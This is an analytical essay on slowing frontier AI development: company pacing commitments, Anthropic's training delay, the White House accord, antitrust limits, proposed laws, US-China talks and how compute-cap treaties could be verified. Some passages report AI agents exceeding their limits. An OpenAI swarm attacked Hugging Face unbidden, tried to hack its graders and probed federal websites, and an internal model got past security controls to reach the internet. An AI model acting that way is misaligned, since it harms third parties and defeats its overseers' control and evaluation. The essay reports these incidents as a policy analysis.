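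The companies' later safety policies included explicit exceptions in case rivals did not take similar precautions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the danger. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Anthropic's policy once had a similar exception, on condition that the company publicly acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

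Such clauses are reasonable for one company, because its caution achieves little if a rival has already created the same danger, but when a group of companies adopts them, one careless developer can release all the others from their promises.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by withdrawing the commitment in its original 2023 policy to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

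### From the employees' statement to the September essay

In July, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The employees who signed it included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

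The signatories did not all mean the same thing by pacing. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, another signatory, said most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They wanted to limit a future acceleration. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified level of capability. It also suggests that domestic regulation might come first, whereas the project's *AI 2040* scenario began with an international deal.

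Amodei asked for an actual slowdown on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The agents also tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

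Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research.

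His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

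OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Musk voiced support within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. The support was useful because each executive learned that the others were open to slowing down, and in a stag hunt it matters whether players are confident that others will cooperate. But only Anthropic had made a commitment, which was to let people watch, not to slow down.

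OpenAI was the first to interrupt its work. It halted some training in the summer after the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company paused training of its latest models in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also attributes the September pause to an incident, but a different one, in which an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

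Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Rivals cannot easily plan around a halt that follows an accident, because they do not know when it will come or how long it will last.

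### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary, although the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the parties consider it "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow. It has four layers:

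1. the company's own safety controls on its frontier models
2. internal monitoring
3. independent audits
4. oversight by the company's board

These layers concern how a company controls its models and who checks that it does, but they leave the company free to choose the date, size and speed of its training runs. An audit could still slow a company indirectly if the board chose to postpone a run because of what the auditors found.

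The politics around the accord also did not favor a slowdown. A few days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference at the signing for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may still help with pacing later, because independent audits could provide the information that any limit on pace would need. Amodei sees it as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

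### What Anthropic stopped and what it did not

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident or specific concern had caused the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

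The delay was one of several voluntary steps. Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments and not permanent commitments.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks | Pretraining of the next generation of models | Current models, later-stage training and smaller experiments |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research on improving future models | Use of that model for safety and security work, and all use of older models |
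| Pause in releases | General release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve | Use of those models inside the company |
| Staff moves | Capabilities work by over 100 technical staff, in addition to dozens who had already moved | Capabilities work by everyone else |

Anthropic therefore kept developing AI. It could go on improving its existing models through reinforcement learning, which needs no new pretraining run. It could also spend the six weeks testing designs for the next model on a small scale, and so might start the run better prepared.

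The staff moves may slow Anthropic more than the delay does. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the people moved include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. If they stay in their new jobs, the effect will last well beyond January. But some of what they learn about alignment may make the next model more useful and easier to sell.

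The pause in releases protects the public from misuse, but it could make restraint harder for other companies. It lengthens the deployment lag, which makes secret racing more attractive in the 2026 pacing model. Rivals would also need another way to learn what Anthropic has.

It is also hard to know how much of the delay was a real sacrifice. Large runs slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or disappointing trial runs. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether Anthropic would have been ready in November.

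### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and it is longer than many recent gaps between releases of competing products. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a month after GPT-5.1 and 23 days after Google's Gemini 3. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was ranking GPT-6.2 Sol by November.

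These comparisons probably exaggerate how much six weeks matters. Companies can release improved versions of a model every month or two without a new pretraining run, and Anthropic has not stopped making such improvements. When rivals had to develop a new kind of training, as they did with reasoning models in 2024, the first to follow OpenAI took 69 days and Anthropic took 165, both longer than six weeks.

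A run that starts late can also still finish on time. The earlier formula for the best length of a run, in which the result is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), gives a rough estimate of what Anthropic would lose by keeping its original finishing date and shortening the run by six weeks. With *g* at about 1.4, cutting six weeks from a run of 8.6 months reduces the result by only about 1.5%, because better chips and methods almost make up for the lost time. Cutting six weeks from a three-month run reduces the result by 37%. Anthropic hasn't published the planned length of the run. The formula understates the loss for a company that already has its chips, because that company gains only from better methods.

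### How a waiting period limits speed

The 14-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each new model can help build the next one even sooner. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei does not think models can yet build their successors without human help, but expects they could soon. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

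If a developer needs *D* days to build each generation with the help of the previous one, and then has to wait *W* days before using the new one, the developer can complete 365/(*D* + *W*) generations a year. The table assumes nothing useful happens during the wait, so it shows the largest effect a wait could have.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
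|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

A 14-day wait barely slows a developer that builds two generations a year. It matters more as development speeds up, and halves the rate once a generation takes only two weeks to build. Longer waits slow development far more. A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year, even if each took no time to build.

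Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days almost unspeakably inadequate. He optimistically assumes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level. Under Anthropic's own rule, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. Under Amodei's proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, which is about as much extra time as Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

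Reuters sees the difference as a sign of pressure on Anthropic to keep up with its rivals and satisfy investors. That is probably right, but it doesn't make Amodei inconsistent, because a law would make his rivals wait too. Anthropic could still have promised to move to 60 days once its main American rivals did the same, although antitrust law would make such a promise risky.

The rule has gaps even at 14 days. Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier". The wait starts when training ends, although an unfinished model may already be useful for research. Older models remain available during the wait, so a developer loses only the new model's improvement over the previous one.

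### What rivals did by early December

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Such limits could eventually restrain development more than a short wait would, but they apply to systems that don't exist yet. The essay did not commit OpenAI to postponing its next run.

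Google DeepMind senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu had credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains the day before. Hassabis's support in September had evidently not led the company to stop using AI to speed up its own research. Musk's support had not led SpaceXAI to make a public commitment either.

Amodei expects other companies to follow good examples, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon take an interest in it. The spread of embedded evaluators fits his account fairly well. Anthropic committed to them in September, the accord called for independent audits later that month, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. But letting in assessors is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing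 a training run. Anthropic's announcement was less than a week old at the start of the first weekend of December, so it is too soon to say whether anyone will copy the delay.

Amodei admits a tension in his approach, because a company has the most influence when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad bargain in which Anthropic pulls others into a race to superintelligence in exchange for safety standards that are still "woefully inadequate". Neither side can easily prove its case, since nobody knows how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic.

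### How embedded evaluators could check a delay

Rivals have little reason to match a delay they can't verify. An embedded evaluator could check Anthropic's delay by examining the records of its computing clusters. Pretraining occupies so many chips for so long that a run would be difficult to hide from someone who can see which jobs are running and who started them. The evaluator would also need a definition of when pretraining starts, because otherwise a company could call the first weeks of the run a trial.

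The 14-day wait is harder to check. Usage logs would show which staff and AI agents had used a new model, but the evaluator would also have to judge what they were using it for. Work on monitoring a model's behavior might count as safety research and also help train the next model. An evaluator who attends meetings and can question staff can judge this better than an auditor who reads a report once a year.

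Evaluators could also help determine whether the delay was a real sacrifice by comparing it with plans the company wrote before the announcement. For future delays, a company could record its schedule with the evaluator in advance.

What rivals learn depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay of several weeks would matter little for a judgment about a company's general safety practices, but it would be a serious problem for a 14-day wait, because rivals might learn of a breach only after the developer had used the new model for a month.

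Dave Karpf, who has long criticized the writings of technology executives, doubts that such arrangements have much force. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a run. In the pacing model, information alone can sometimes be enough, because rivals can threaten to resume racing. But a regulator's fine would be a much better penalty, since it wouldn't endanger everyone else.

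### Why antitrust law complicates an agreement

The companies could agree on a slower pace, but Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts generally treat a simple agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any harm. The government can prosecute, and anyone the agreement injures can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to start any large training run before March, a customer could argue that they had conspired to withhold a better product.

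Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected the public from unsafe buildings. Antitrust law also covers agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. Delaying a dangerous technology differs from delaying a beneficial one, but a company's lawyers couldn't be confident that a court would treat them differently.

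Each company can still slow down by itself and respond to what it sees others do. Publicly offering to slow down if a named rival does the same is riskier, because regulators may treat it as an invitation to collude. Swapping plans for future runs could also cause legal trouble, which is one reason for evaluators to publish their findings instead of passing them privately between competitors. Sharing warnings about security or safety flaws carries much less legal risk.

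The law also lets companies lobby together for a rule that would slow them all down. That helps to explain why executives who all said they wanted a slower pace published separate essays and asked for legislation. The government has several ways to help:

- Congress could set the pace itself or exempt specified agreements from antitrust law.
- The Justice Department can state in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement, though this wouldn't stop private lawsuits.
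- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give participants a defense against antitrust claims.

All of these need a government that wants a slower pace, and the Trump administration has said it doesn't. Antitrust law also doesn't excuse a company for refusing to take steps it could lawfully take alone.

### Bills in Congress

Amodei's November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. It would also require outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and provide power to block training or deployment when safeguards are too weak for a model's capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early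 December, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to controlling the pace of development, because it would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

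### Regulatory capture and the share offering

Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that a leading company could help write rules that it can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this by covering only companies at or near the frontier, which have the most money. He also opposes weakening state laws or companies' liability for harm, and Mowshowitz quotes him saying that following the new rules "should not protect AI companies from liability". A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for weaker state laws and less liability.

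Capture could still happen less obviously. A waiting period that applies equally to everyone at the frontier may preserve the companies' current ranking, and Anthropic was near the top. Rules on risk assessments and security could also make it harder for new companies to reach the frontier. Congress could reduce this danger by letting an independent regulator set the thresholds and by giving weaker developers time to comply. If Congress abandoned regulation, the same few companies would decide for themselves how fast to go.

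The timing of Anthropic's share offering made critics more suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for the offering, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before it published a report in June calling on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, that it was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the offering. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but thinks this is why the industry can't regulate itself.

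Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. The announcement could have been an attempt to look responsible to new shareholders, but telling them that the next product would be late also put the share price at risk. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the essay contained other news, but it suggests that investors won't always punish a short delay.

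Motives matter less for steps outsiders can check. If evaluators confirm that no run began before January, the delay was real whatever the reasons. They matter more for predicting what Anthropic will do when restraint becomes expensive. On that question Karpf has the better argument, because the company now has public shareholders and withdrew its most costly promise in February.

### Too little restraint, or too much

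Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after the November essay. He thinks the only safe response is to stop the car.

Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous the next few generations of models are, and whether developers will recognize the danger before they reach it. Slowing down gives developers time to act on warnings like the Hugging Face attack if these keep coming before anything worse, but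 a few extra weeks would help very little if a model could become uncontrollable without such a warning.

Other critics think that even a modest slowdown could end the United States' lead over China. Anthropic's delay probably won't, because the national lead depends on the most advanced American company, and OpenAI and Google are still developing new models. A law that applied to every American developer would be a greater threat to the lead. With two generations of models a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set American developers back by up to three or four months each year. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would close a seven-month gap in about two years.

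That estimate is pessimistic because work would continue during the waits and Chinese developers have far fewer chips. They also learn partly from American results, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. Amodei, who puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most, wants to protect it with tighter export controls while American companies take more care. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that people who want rapid progress should support pacing too: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's two unplanned halts give this argument some support, since accidents also cause delays. But a country can't wait indefinitely while a rival catches up, so longer waits depend more on whether China will accept limits too.

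## Agreements between states to limit training runs

No agreement between states limits how large a training run may be or when it may start. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue about the risks of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The European Union and California require developers to disclose information about their largest models but don't cap the training runs. The most detailed proposal for a limit, a draft treaty from November 2025, would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra.

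### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks had no second round. China announced a new dialogue after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

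On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss AI and trade, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House described the same two steps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to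 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

It isn't clear whether the November round took place. Bessent said on November 10 that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share methods for testing models. The leaders met for about an hour on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, but it doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,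 Bessent says* (2026). That agreement broadens the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons but doesn't cover training. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety, which Xinhua's account doesn't confirm.

Even a working channel between the US and China wouldn't slow anyone down, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. The channel could still make simultaneous runs somewhat safer if a warning from one country arrived in time to stop a similar accident in the other. But sending a warning would reveal how far a country's developers have got and that they have lost control of something, so its government may wait until the damage is public.

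Calls during a crisis also require the other side to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) state a sensible conclusion in the title of their analysis, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

### Laws that count FLOP without limiting it

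Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be well before training ends. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, but the Act doesn't limit how large a model a developer may train if it meets these duties.

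California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which is unusual because most rules take effect when a model is released to the public. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than the Colossus 2 data center loses in value in two hours if its owner writes it off over five years.

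The US federal government once had a similar rule. A 2023 executive order made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked it in January 2025, a month before xAI released the first model estimated to have exceeded that threshold.

These thresholds are a poor guide to what a model can do. If Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models at or below 10²⁶ FLOP, as backslashN's post reports, those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. But the laws have laid some groundwork for a treaty, because developers now have to count their training compute and lawmakers have had to decide what to include. The AI Act counts synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and SB 53 counts reinforcement learning. Developers still do the counting themselves, and neither law provides for inspectors to check the figures at data centers.

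### A draft treaty that would stop large runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published the most complete treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to carry out inspections. The table compares the proposed limits with three earlier training runs.

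| Computation | Rule in the draft | A run of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance and inspectors may monitor it | GPT-3 (2020), 3 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025), 5 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²³ |

The first two comparisons use the rule of six operations per parameter per fragment of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion fragments. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. The R1-Zero figure assumes that its 512 chips worked at 15% to 35% of their peak speed for 198 hours. The draft would therefore have banned V3 outright, but the R1-Zero run, which turned V3 into a reasoning model, would have been a borderline case. Under the draft,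 existing models could stay in use, and the technical body could allow exceptions in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars, would have to move to a registered site that inspectors monitor. New chips would go straight from the factory to these sites. At 35% of peak speed, 16 H100s need 5.7 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is low enough to prevent secret pretraining at that scale on a single small cluster. The limit is less convincing as a barrier to further training of an existing model. The same chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in seven months, and a group could use that time to make a strong open-weight model much more capable without registering anything.

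The draft treaty's most intrusive part is a ban on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, including work on better training algorithms and on methods for training on scattered or consumer hardware. Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in organizations and rely on whistleblowers. Enforcing the ban would be much harder than counting chips, because a new algorithm may begin as a page of notes. The ban would also restrict people who have done nothing dangerous, including some alignment researchers. Without it, though, a limit on computation would get weaker every year as algorithms improve.

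A country that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection of the site. The draft's penalties range from trade sanctions to, in extreme cases, sabotaging or destroying hardware, and could apply to countries that never joined. The last resort is therefore the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed without a treaty, but under the draft, countries would first have agreed on the limit and on a way to investigate.

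Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. The sacrifice would be very large, because no developer could train a new frontier model. Whether it is justified depends on how much warning developers will get, which Häggström and Amodei disagree about. A ceiling that rises over time, as in *AI 2040*, would require a smaller sacrifice.

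### How inspectors could check a limit

Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. For training runs, inspectors would have to find the data centers, count the chips, and establish what the chips are computing, all without revealing the developers' secrets.

| Task | What works today | What somebody still has to build or arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Factory output, sales records, serial numbers | Records of chips that smugglers have already moved |
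| Find data centers | Satellite images, electricity records | A reliable way to find sites of one or two megawatts |
| Inspect a site | Counting chips, fitting tamper-evident seals | Legal access |
| Check what a cluster computes | Job logs, power readings, repeating parts of a run with the developer's help | Monitors or chips that a hostile owner can't fool |
| Protect secrets | Supervised access for a few inspectors | A sealed computing facility that both sides trust |

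Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the special memory they need, so inspectors could count chips by starting from these companies' output, following the shipments and comparing the total with what they find on site. The AI Futures Project thinks two cooperating governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Under a low cap on training compute, though, even a small number of untraced chips matters. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, a round number for illustration, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000. Gathered in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and a thousand of them could do it in 33 days.

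Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI, for example, could estimate the size of the Horinger site from its cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to detect, because a thousand H100s need only one or two megawatts, no more than many factories use. Software can help locate chips by measuring how quickly each one answers a message. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the sender. A chip in Beijing couldn't pass for one in Singapore, because its reply to a sender in Singapore would take at least 30 milliseconds. But the method needs a secret key inside the chip that nobody can copy, and it can't locate a chip that its owner has disconnected.

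If data centers keep serving customers under an agreement, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are, since Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 43 minutes if every chip worked on it. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of its data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen segments of the run and check whether they get the same parameters. If the developer has falsified 5% of the segments, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, inspectors have to accept small differences in the results, but not differences large enough to hide cheating.

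Repeating segments of a declared training run shows whether it is genuine, but a developer could also run an undeclared one on the same chips. Hiding a tenth of the working time of 10,000 chips provides as much computing power as hiding 1,000 chips, so inspectors have to account for nearly all the work a cluster does. One cheap safeguard is to limit the connections between groups of chips. This hinders pretraining, in which all the chips constantly exchange updates, but still lets a small group answer a customer's question by itself.

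Verification depends partly on hardware that nobody has shown to be secure against its owner. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. They warn that many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from supposedly protected Intel and AMD processors, and a government that owns the data center could spend far more.

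**Protecting secrets.** To repeat part of a run, inspectors need the developer's code, data and parameters, which a thief would also want. The usual proposal is to repeat it inside a sealed facility on the developer's premises that reports only whether the run complied. The host would worry that the facility leaked secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it. To address both concerns, each side could buy several identical machines, let the other pick some at random to take apart, and then install the rest.

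A complete shutdown would be much simpler to verify than a cap, because inspectors can tell from the power supply whether a data center is running. Nearly all the hard problems come from letting the chips continue with permitted work. An agreement that needed to take effect within months would probably have to start with a few large sites and accept some uncertainty about the rest.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

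Algorithms improve, so developers need less computation each year to train a model of the same ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *k* a year, a cap on training runs that begins at 10²⁵ FLOP must fall to 10²⁵/*kᵗ* FLOP after *t* years to keep the same effect.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ |
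| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's estimate of threefold a year, which means the cap has to drop to about 4 × 10²³ after three years. Verification also gets harder, because equivalent runs need fewer chips. To finish within 90 days, a developer needs about 3,700 H100s for the original 10²⁵ run, 140 for its equivalent three years later and 15 after five years, which is under MIRI's limit for unregistered clusters.

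The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined many tests into one scale and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual improvements and found that the largest gains depended on scale, so algorithms had improved much more slowly for small models. If that holds for newer methods, a cap on training runs would partly slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it, because it would keep models small. It would also prevent the large experiments in which developers discover what works. AI systems that do research could speed up progress, and they would still be available under a treaty that leaves existing models running.

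A treaty could set a schedule for lowering its thresholds or, like MIRI's draft, let a technical body change them. A schedule would be safer politically, because a country could try to block any reduction that needed a vote. But the schedule could become too strict if progress slowed. In disclosure laws, by contrast, lawmakers have reason to raise the threshold as models grow, because these laws are meant to cover only the largest ones.

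A developer could also spread a training run across several smaller sites. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) had eight groups of chips train separately for long stretches and combine their results only occasionally. The groups exchanged 500 times less data than in ordinary training, with no loss of quality in a test on small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, far below the level MIRI's draft would ban. But a hundred hidden sites with 15 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 22 days if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency. MIRI's draft therefore treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. This gives inspectors the right to act if they find the sites, but doesn't help them find them.

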